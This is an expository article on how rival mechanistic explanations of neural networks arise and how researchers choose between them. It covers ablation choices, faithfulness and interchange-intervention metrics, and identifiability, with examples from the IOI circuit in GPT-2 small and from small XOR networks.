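# Choosing between rival mechanistic explanations of the same neural network

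## Circuits, ablations and what makes two explanations rivals

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training adjusts a network's weights, which can number in the billions, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained weights carry out, so researchers try to recover it afterwards. A mechanistic explanation identifies a set of parts inside the network and the algorithm that those parts carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists hoped-for uses of such explanations, such as monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning or predicting what a system will do in a situation nobody has tried. These uses require the explanation to be correct, but two explanations that contradict each other can fit the same recordings of a network's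 internal activity and pass the same experimental tests.

### The network as a graph

The standard example is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score, called a logit, to every token that could come next. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. Each position in the text has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which starts as a code for the token and its place in the text. Twelve layers then add to these numbers in turn.

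Each layer has twelve attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how much to draw from the current position and each earlier one, then adds their contents to the stream in those proportions. An MLP works on each position separately, transforming the information already there. The numbers these parts produce on a given text are called activations, and they change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training.

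Every part's input is the sum of what earlier parts have added, so researchers can draw the network as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs, with an edge wherever one part's output feeds a later part's input. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counted 32,491 edges between them, treating each head as having three inputs, two that set its attention weights and one that supplies the content it copies.

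### One sentence and a proposed algorithm

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) wanted a behaviour simple enough to explain from end to end, and chose indirect object identification (IOI). For example, the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, which appears once, whereas the subject, "John", appears twice. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for this kind of work, describes IOI as the most-replicated task in the literature on finding circuits.

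Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and measured performance by the logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

Their proposed algorithm finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. They assigned each step to particular attention heads. Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention of the Name Mover Heads to "John". The Name Mover Heads then copy the name they still attend to, "Mary".

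### Ablating the Name Movers

To ablate a component is to overwrite its activation and see what changes. To ablate the three Name Mover Heads, for example, a researcher first runs GPT-2 small on the sentence about Mary and John and records the logit difference. The researcher then runs the model again, replacing the heads' output with another value before it is added to the residual stream. Every later component computes from the altered stream as usual. The measured effect is the drop in the logit difference from the first run to the second.

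Researchers must choose what value replaces an ablated head's activation. The obvious value, zero, is arbitrary, and later parts of the network may depend on the head's usual average as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero. They preferred the head's average activation over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Laura gave a drink to". This average keeps the information about grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. A third option is to use the head's activation on just one of these three-name sentences.

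When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying. So a small drop does not show that a component contributed nothing in the intact network. An ablation shows how the network behaves without the component, and what the component normally does must still be inferred.

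### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI contains 26 heads in seven groups, including one group that pushes the output away from the right answer. The usual test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's output then matches the whole network's.

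With the logit difference as the yardstick, let F(C) be the average, over many sentences, of

logit(right name) − logit(wrong name)

when only the circuit C is intact, and F(N) the same average for the whole network N. Wang and colleagues reported the gap |F(N) − F(C)|. It came to 0.46 against a full score of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the performance. They left all the MLPs running normally, however, and the network could no longer do the task when they ablated every MLP after the first. The 87% is therefore a figure for the attention heads with the MLPs' help.

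Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a ratio instead:

f(C) = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(N) − F(∅))

Here F(∅) is the score with every component ablated. A value of 0 means the circuit scores no better than this, and 1 means it scores the same as the whole network. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit omits heads that make the right answer less likely.

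The other common yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two probability distributions over the entire vocabulary:

KL(N ‖ C) = Σₜ pN(t) · log( pN(t) / pC(t) )

The sum runs over every token t that could come next, where pN(t) is the probability the whole network gives t and pC(t) is the probability the circuit gives it. Researchers average the result over prompts, and 0 means identical predictions. GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of 49% on average, so roughly half the probability goes to other tokens. Unlike this sum, the logit difference doesn't measure how a circuit distributes that half, so a circuit could distinguish Mary from John perfectly and still rank "the" above both.

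### An interchange intervention on the same sentence

Ablation with a value from another sentence is a case of activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run into another. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe three runs: a clean run on the original prompt, a corrupt run on an altered prompt that lacks the relevant signal, and a patched run that mixes the two. Copying a component's corrupt value into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, while copying its clean value into the corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient.

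An interchange intervention tests the further prediction that the proposed algorithm and the network will give the same output when the researcher makes the same swap in both. For example, the base could be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the source "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer to both is Mary, but John, the repeated name, first appears after Mary in the base and before Mary in the source.

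If the S-Inhibition Heads pass on that place and the Name Movers then avoid it, carrying the source's value over to the base in the algorithm gives the instruction "avoid the first name". The first name in the base is Mary, so the algorithm outputs John. To make the same change in the network, the researcher runs the source sentence, records the output of the four S-Inhibition Heads, then runs the base sentence with those outputs in place of the heads' own and reads off the logits. Wang and colleagues did this across their dataset, and the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −0.99. John had become the more probable answer, although it is not the correct answer to either sentence.

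That result rules out a competing account on which the heads pass on only the name to avoid. The name is "John" in both runs, so the swap should have changed nothing. It also counts against a pure place account, which would predict a full reversal to somewhere near −3.55. Wang and colleagues went on to vary the two signals separately:

| Signal about the name | Place signal as in the base | Place signal inverted |
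|---|---|---|
| As in the base | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The six averages are close to 2.31 × place + 0.99 × name, where each signal counts as 1 when original and −1 when inverted, and a random name counts as 0. The heads carry both signals, and the place signal has more than twice the weight of the name signal. Mueller and colleagues later searched for the best way to assign the two signals to the four heads, and matched three heads to the place and the fourth to the name.

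Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, sums up many such trials. It is the share of swaps after which algorithm and network give the same output:

IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[ A(b; X ← X(s)) = N(b; V ← V(s)) ]

The sum runs over the pairs of base b and source s in a dataset D. X is a variable in the algorithm A, V is the group of activations supposed to hold it, and X(s) and V(s) are their values on the source. The bracket equals 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. Replacing the first carry with the second makes the schoolbook algorithm output 32 instead of 42 for 17 + 25. A network that stores the carry in V should also output 32 when V is set to its value from 30 + 47.

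This is a harder test than getting the answers right. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a small network answers all four possible inputs correctly but has an IIA of only 81.25%, because six of the 32 possible swaps give an output that the algorithm does not predict.

### Two routes to an explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide the field's methods into two kinds. In "where-then-what" methods, researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then work out what its parts compute. They test the circuit by its faithfulness or by the closely related circuit error. Wang and colleagues mostly worked this way, tracing the computation back from the output head by head. In "what-then-where" methods, researchers first write down a candidate algorithm, then search the activations for places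 that could hold its variables, using IIA as the test. Sharkey and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, calling the two approaches "reverse engineering" and "concept-based interpretability".

A high faithfulness score supports a choice of parts but doesn't identify the algorithm they carry out, so two people can accept the same circuit and interpret it differently. A high IIA does support a particular algorithm, but only one that somebody thought to propose. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic method for choosing the candidates. For *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, researchers proposed a few by hand. A network may use an algorithm that nobody has proposed. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned to add with Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

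### When two explanations are rivals

Two explanations are rivals when they concern the same behaviour of the same network, at the same level of detail, and cannot both be true. Many explanations that seem to disagree fail one of these conditions.

Two teams that both study "IOI" may be explaining different behaviours if they use different comparison sentences, because those sentences help to define the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the altered prompt replaces one of the names with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which differs from simply producing the right name.

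When two explanations only seem to be rivals, the most common reason is that they describe the network at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the algorithm a system follows from the physical machinery that carries it out, and a true account of one does not compete with a true account of the other. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines this relation precisely. One of its examples is a tiny network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x and y. Its three internal units compute x − y, y − x and x + y, with any negative result set to zero, and the output is half their sum. For 5 and 3, the units hold 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. The network can also be described as checking which number is larger and outputting that one. This description follows from the first if we drop the third unit as a separate variable, merge the other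 two into one, and keep only the information about which number is larger. Two accounts are not rivals if steps like these lead from one to the other and interventions on the simpler account still match interventions on the detailed one.

Incompatible content is the hardest condition to define. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By that criterion, they found very small networks with thousands of incompatible explanations, all with perfect scores. The second half of the criterion is too strict when a network has redundant circuits. Wang and colleagues imagine a network with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. An explanation that names either one is faithful, and it is true if it claims only that this circuit can produce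 the behaviour. If it claims that nothing else in the network does so, it is false, and the right explanation includes both circuits. Papers usually refer to "the circuit" for a task, which suggests the exclusive claim, and Méloux and colleagues list examples. Different edges also don't always mean different computations. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits that looked distinct but found no reliable sign that they computed different things.

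Some conflicts remain after this sorting. Mahale analysed GPT-2 small on IOI thousands of times, varying the settings within the range that published work uses, and summarised each resulting circuit in a short statement of where the behaviour comes from. The most common statement was that it comes mainly from the early layers, and the second most common was that it comes mainly from the late layers. Both statements describe the same network and task at the same coarse level of detail, and they cannot both be right.

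Structural biologists have faced this kind of problem for much longer. A crystallographer fires X-rays at a protein crystal, records how they scatter, and proposes an arrangement of atoms that would produce that pattern. A wrong arrangement can fit tolerably well, and respected laboratories have confidently published wrong ones, so the field built routine checks against them. As Geiger and colleagues stress, neural network researchers can measure and alter every activation exactly, which gives them an advantage over crystallographers. But they still have to infer the algorithm from those activations, and a good fit can mislead them there too.

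## Why several explanations can fit one network perfectly

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. An experiment that records only the sum of two numbers cannot determine either number, since 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 give the same sum. Méloux and colleagues applied this idea to mechanistic explanations, calling an explanation identifiable under a set of tests if no incompatible explanation also passes them. To see whether the field's usual tests make explanations identifiable, they trained networks small enough for a computer to go through the candidate explanations one by one.

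### One XOR network, tens of thousands of explanations

The networks learned logic gates, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. The main example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Building XOR from AND, OR and NOT requires intermediate steps, and many different steps would work, so it makes sense to ask which ones a network uses. The network in this example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR without mistakes.

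Méloux and colleagues first took each possible circuit, a selection of the network's neurons and connections, and ran it on its own. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they went through the neurons layer by layer and listed every logic gate that matched a neuron's activations. The 85 circuits had 45,543 complete interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

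They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They accepted a mapping only if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 1. After they dropped any mapping that a broader one already covered, 159 perfect minimal mappings remained, with some for each formula.

Another XOR network in the same study shows why there are so many interpretations. It had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations, and the paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In half of them, the two first-layer neurons compute NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). A neuron in the next layer has one activation when both inputs are 1, another when both are 0, and a third when they differ. A logic gate has only two values, so whoever interprets the neuron must choose a threshold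 that splits the three activations into two groups, and either of two thresholds fits the recordings. A threshold of 0.777 separates "both 1" from the rest, which the first layer had already done. A threshold of 0.987 separates "different" from the rest, which means that the neuron has already computed XOR and the output neuron can pass the answer on.

Other interpretations disagree only about cases that never arise. With the line at 0.777, the neuron could be computing the OR of NAND and NOR, or copying NAND. The two would differ only if NAND were 0 while NOR was 1. This can't happen, because NAND is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and NOR is then 0 too.

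Some of the extra explanations are trivial variants. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR on this network, and four passed the interchange test. One amounts to "at least one, and not both", another to "not (both or neither)". These are the same logic with some 0s and 1s relabelled, and they map onto the same neurons, so the totals overstate how many different algorithms pass the tests. The two ways of drawing the line matter more, because they differ on whether the network has finished computing XOR by the second layer.

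### Larger networks and harder training

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The true numbers of interpretations are higher, because Méloux and colleagues kept the search manageable by examining only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network's parts and ignoring gates spread over several neurons.

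Incomplete training does not seem to account for the multiple explanations. The networks were trained until their error was low but not zero, yet training them for longer changed the number of algorithms that fitted only modestly and did not change the number of mappings per algorithm. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had more than one explanation.

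Training a network on more tasks did reduce the number of explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several gates at once, the number fell with each added gate up to four, then levelled off. They had expected a network with more tasks to use its neurons more efficiently, leaving fewer available for each task. Language models learn many more tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations, but they are also much larger, which increased it in these experiments. The toy results can't show which effect is stronger in language models.

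Listing every valid circuit soon becomes impossible as networks grow, but part of a larger network can still be small enough to search fully. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. It had 784 inputs, two layers of 128 neurons, three layers of three neurons, and an output. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the narrow part, from the first three-neuron layer to the output. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

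### Underspecification and overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper distinguishes two reasons why incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well.

Underspecification means that the researcher has not gathered enough evidence from the network to choose between explanations that make different claims. It usually affects methods that only observe the network, such as probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from the network's activations. Many different classifiers can fit the same recorded activations. The choice between "OR" and "copy NAND" above has the same problem, since no ordinary input distinguishes them.

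Overdetermination occurs when the network itself contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour on their own. So an experiment that isolates any one of them will succeed. This is mainly a problem for causal methods, including ablation and circuit discovery.

The paper recommends addressing underspecification by narrowing the range of explanations researchers will accept, for instance by allowing only simple classifiers. It recommends more thorough interventions for overdetermination. Narrowing the range could also produce a unique answer in an overdetermined network, but that answer might include one pathway and rule out the other.

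To make "unique" precise, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an interpretability task by three choices: the questions to ask about the network, the explanations to consider, and a measure of error. Each explanation e then has an average error

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest L. A change to the questions or to the list of candidates can therefore make the same network identifiable or not.

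### A network with two sufficient pathways

The paper works through the smallest case of overdetermination. The input X is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, where p is neither 0 nor 1. Two internal nodes copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1:

A = X,  B = X,  Y = A or B

The output Y therefore always equals X. The candidate circuits are {A, B}, {A}, {B} and the empty circuit ∅. The standard faithfulness test sets every node outside the circuit to 0 and compares the result with the whole network's output. Circuit {A} gives "A or 0" and circuit {B} gives "0 or B", both of which equal X. These two circuits and {A, B} all have zero error. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 even when X is 1.

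Preferring smaller circuits makes the problem worse, because it rules out {A, B}, the only complete account, and still leaves {A} and {B} tied at one node each. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any score that ignores the nodes' names must rate {A} and {B} equally.

Forcing one node at a time does distinguish between the circuits. Suppose X is 0 and a researcher forces A to 1. The network outputs 1, but circuit {B} wrongly predicts that the output will stay at 0 because it doesn't include A. Forcing B to 1 refutes {A} in the same way. The table gives each circuit's probability of a wrong prediction, including cases where the researcher forces a node to 0.

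| Circuit | No forcing | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 | A forced to 0 | B forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | p | 1 | 1 | p | p |
| {A} | 0 | 0 | 1 − p | p | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 1 − p | 0 | 0 | p |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Forcing A to 1 is an interchange intervention, because A would have the value 1 on a source input of 1. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can therefore separate explanations that tie on faithfulness. More generally, as long as some candidate passes every test, more tests can only narrow the set of perfect candidates.

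In this example, the pathways and the interventions that would expose them were already known. In a large network, a redundant pathway may operate only in some contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal it. The 159 mappings in the XOR network all passed tests using interchange interventions. When explanations remain tied, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them, which in this example means saying that either pathway suffices.

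### Why the smallest circuit may be the wrong one

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits, and many circuit searches similarly look for the fewest edges that preserve the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their networks. They also questioned why an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it involves one more node.

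Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, extended the two-pathway argument to circuits in general. They describe a circuit as a combination of AND gates, which need all of their inputs, OR gates, which need any one of their inputs, and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs' contributions. They proved that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate, and it doesn't matter which. So a network with ten separate two-input OR gates has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest circuits, all equally faithful.

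Most search methods can't recover the missing edges, because they start from a normal run and corrupt parts of it. Corrupting one input to an OR gate does nothing while the other input is intact. The reverse procedure starts from a corrupted run and restores one part at a time. It finds every input to an OR gate, since restoring any one of them reactivates the gate, but it misses inputs to AND gates, which need all their inputs restored. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore combine the two procedures. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead describes removing a known set of components and looking for others whose ablation then has a larger effect than before.

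In a pretrained language model, a very small circuit can also be a poor guide to how the intact network works. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 repeatedly for circuits that perform indirect object identification (IOI). They penalised overlap between searches and found accurate circuits that shared very few edges. Eleven edges appeared in every circuit, and with these edges alone the model gave the right name more than 90% of the time. An exhaustive search within the eleven found a three-edge circuit that gave the right name 86.7% of the time with every other edge set to zero. The three edges form a single path from the input through the first MLP and attention head 10.7 to the output.

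Yet the whole network doesn't need any one of these three edges. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed a single one from the otherwise intact network, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or above. When they removed any two, it fell to about 31%. The three edges seemed indispensable as a set only when the researchers mixed sentences in which the right name comes first with sentences in which it comes second. On this mixture, removing all three edges from the circuits found earlier cut their average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing, and new searches that had to avoid the three edges produced no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. When the researchers separated the two kinds of sentence, they found sparse, accurate circuits for each kind that used none of the three edges.

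The path is also odd because it runs through head 10.7, which Wang and colleagues had listed among the heads that push the output away from the right answer. Perhaps nothing in the three-edge circuit directs the head's attention, so it draws on all positions about equally. If it lowers the score of every name it reads, it would lower the repeated name's score twice and the right name's score once. The circuit would then get the right answer by a shortcut, using the head differently from the way the intact network does.

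### When alternatives are common in language models

Researchers can choose a small group of components in a language model and test all its subsets, though they cannot list every explanation of the whole model. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* for groups of 12 neurons, each of which has 4,096 subsets. The study responded to a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed 18 neurons. This kind of demonstration shows that the removed neurons affect the answer, but not whether removing a smaller or entirely different group would have had the same effect.

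Yavuz tested three smaller language models on questions that take two steps to answer. For example, "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires finding the main character, Simba, and then the killer, Scar. For each question that a model answered correctly by a clear enough margin, Yavuz selected 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations with those recorded when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer counted as flipped if the first step's answer then had a higher logit than the correct answer.

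| Language model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips an answer (range across questions) | Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Twelve randomly chosen neurons never flipped an answer. The full selected group was rarely necessary, and in 17 of the 28 cases where the answer flipped, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip it.

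Such alternatives were common when the language model was unsure of its answer. Non-overlapping subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's logit led by less than 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by 4 or more. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after seeing some of the results.

A pattern like this is expected because the neurons' effects were close to additive. Two separate subsets can each flip an answer only if the whole group can shift the logits about twice as far as a flip requires, which is easier when the lead is small. Each subset can change the answer, but neither has been shown to produce the right answer by itself, so they don't amount to two sufficient pathways like A and B. They do rule out the claim that only one particular group of neurons matters.

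In a separate experiment on capital cities, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B whose removal cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. In eight of ten questions, non-overlapping subsets of the 12 each accounted for at least half of the group's effect. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The subsets were therefore rival explanations of a general drop in performance, and there was no sign that any of them carried information about a particular capital.

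### When alternatives are rare

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, found much less ambiguity on the IOI task. They studied GPT-2 small and five networks with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random starting point. In each network, they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads, using pairs of sentences that differ in which name occurs twice. They copied the subset's outputs at the last word from one sentence into the other, and called the subset sufficient if this switched the answer in more than 90% of 2,048 pairs.

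Each network had exactly one smallest sufficient set of heads. In GPT-2 small, this set was three of the four S-Inhibition Heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. In each of the other five networks, it was a pair, and He and colleagues checked that none of the other 10,295 possible pairs among the 144 heads was sufficient.

The test makes it somewhat more likely that only one pair of heads will pass. To switch the answer, a set of heads must move the logit difference more than halfway from one sentence's value to the other's. If the heads' contributions add up and all point the same way, two sets with no head in common can't both do that, because together they would move it more than the whole way. Overlapping pairs could still have passed, so finding only one that did is evidence of a narrow bottleneck.

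The smallest set also depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% increases the smallest set for GPT-2 small, among the 14 heads, from three heads to four. In one of the other networks, the smallest set went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of training, only because the best pair's success rate dipped below 95% and then recovered. Accuracy on the task stayed between 98.5% and 99.2% during that time.

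*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct search for alternatives. In each of four language models, the researchers found a circuit for animacy (whether something is alive), deleted all of its edges, and ran the same search on what remained. The second search found no compact replacement with meaningful faithfulness in any of the models. The paper acknowledges that a backup could still exist if it used many more edges or appeared only on different data. Deleting the whole circuit also breaks any rival that needs one of the deleted edges, so the search could not detect overlapping alternatives of the kind that He and colleagues tested.

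These results concern particular tasks and tests, and they don't show that ambiguity decreases as networks grow. Bayat Makou and colleagues found signs of ambiguity in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, though circuits with different edges may still compute the same thing.

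## How the choice of ablation and metric changes which circuit wins

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network and how they measure the result, so changing either choice can change which circuit scores highest. This complicates the recommendation in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) to keep the circuit with the higher score. The paper compared two automated methods for finding circuits. Both returned circuits that overlapped heavily with ones researchers had already found, but one method's circuits were less faithful, so the paper concluded that circuits should be compared by faithfulness rather than overlap.

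### The settings behind a score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven published circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. The studies differed in how finely they divided the network and in whether they ablated nodes, which changes the input to every later component, or edges, which changes the input to only one. They replaced activations with zero, random noise, an average, or the activation from another prompt (resampling). Some studies ablated every token position, while others ablated only the positions where the proposed circuit doesn't operate. They also differed in whether they ablated the circuit itself or everything outside it.

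Miller and colleagues then retested Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, which had originally scored 87%. They changed one setting at a time:

| Original setting | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate nodes | Ablate edges | Higher |
| Replace with an average | Replace by resampling | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate only where the circuit doesn't operate | Ablate non-circuit parts at every position | Lower |
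| Average over few sentences | Average over many | Higher |
| Divide the average logit differences | Divide for each sentence, then average | Higher |

Some combinations scored below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name, and others scored above 100%, meaning it favoured the right name more strongly than the whole network does. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis specifies both edges and positions, and the combination that best matches it had a median score well above 100%.

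The last row of the table involves only arithmetic. Suppose the whole network's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's total by the network's gives 4 out of 5, or 80%, while averaging the circuit's separate scores of 50% and 200% gives 125%. Miller and colleagues also found that the middle half of scores across sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore have a good average even if it overshoots on some sentences and fails on others.

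The number of sentences used to compute the replacement average also matters. The blog post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* reported that an average over about four sentences was enough to reproduce the 87%. The researchers suspect that an average over so few sentences still carries traces of particular names, which push the network towards particular wrong answers. Averaging over more sentences removes those traces.

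### Different ablations set different tasks

Some of these disagreements arise because the ablation helps define what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny network whose weights were compiled from a short program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position in a string, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges gives an attention head positional information. Zero ablation erases this information and breaks the network, while resampling leaves it intact because it is the same in every string. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

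An earlier study tested three discovery algorithms that used resampling or an approximation to it, but it treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues compared the algorithms' output with the resampling circuit instead, and had all three work with edges, each algorithm recovered the circuit perfectly.

Resampling can also hide part of the computation that researchers want to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a task on computer code in which both prompts in each pair contain the same variable name. Swapping activations within a pair never changes the name, so the test misses the components that copy it to the end of the prompt. Mean ablation removes this information because it averages activations over many pairs with different names. In early experiments, the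 researchers got good scores much more easily with resampling, but they found the resulting circuits less satisfactory and chose mean ablation.

For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the network expect a name, and mean ablation if that expectation is taken as given. A reader of the blog post pointed out that this depends on which texts are averaged. Using the average over ordinary web pages would remove the expectation of a name, as zero ablation does.

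Two circuits found with different ablations may therefore be answers to different questions, in which case they aren't rivals. That resolves a dispute only if both teams say what they are taking as given, and researchers still choose different ablations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation throughout. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which describes a way to retrain a network so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, uses resampling. Under mean ablation, its circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in two language models and 0.92 in a third.

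### Measuring the effect

The metric can also change where a behaviour seems to occur. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) revisited a claim that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts about a subject at the last token of the subject's name. When the researchers patched MLP outputs at every position, the last subject token stood out more if they measured the effect by the probability of the answer than by the logit difference.

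*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives a reason to expect such discrepancies. Components mostly add to the logits, but probability is not linear in the logits. If there are only two possible answers and their logits are equal, a component that adds 2 to the right answer's logit raises its probability from 50% to 88%. If the right answer already leads by 6, the same addition raises its probability from 99.75% to 99.97%, so a probability metric makes the component look important only in the first case. The paper recommends using several metrics, including at least one that is roughly linear in the logits.

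Automated discovery adds more choices that can affect the circuit. Testing every edge by ablation is slow, so many methods estimate each edge's effect from gradients, average the estimates over prompts and keep the edges with the largest values. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied these steps in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On the Greater-Than task, in which a text such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" should continue with a number above 32, two configurations of the same method gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges. These circuits disagreed with the whole network on 20% and 19% of prompts, respectively. The reported overlap implies that they shared only three edges.

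Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts to GPT-2 small by adding random noise to each token's embedding, and found that the noise level changed which edges a circuit-discovery method selected. They recommend repeating an analysis over a range of noise levels, since a circuit that appears at only one level may be an artefact of that choice.

### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

In the analyses of IOI in GPT-2 small described earlier, Mahale varied many settings together to see how often the conclusion would change. The plan, which Mahale registered before running the main analysis, combined seven discovery methods, seven ablations, four kinds of corrupted prompt (for the ablations that use them), four metrics, three size thresholds, two prompt formats and five random samples of prompts. One discovery method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations.

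A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers dominate it (early, middle or late) and how widely it spreads through the network. Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement, because no circuit met the required score in the rest. Mahale then calculated the flip rate, the probability that two combinations chosen at random give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

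Here N is the total number of statements, and the sum runs over the distinct statements, each occurring n times. The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement (early layers, widely spread) made up 41.1% of the total, and the second most common (late layers, sparse) made up 28.5%. For the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the edges found in either circuit were in both.

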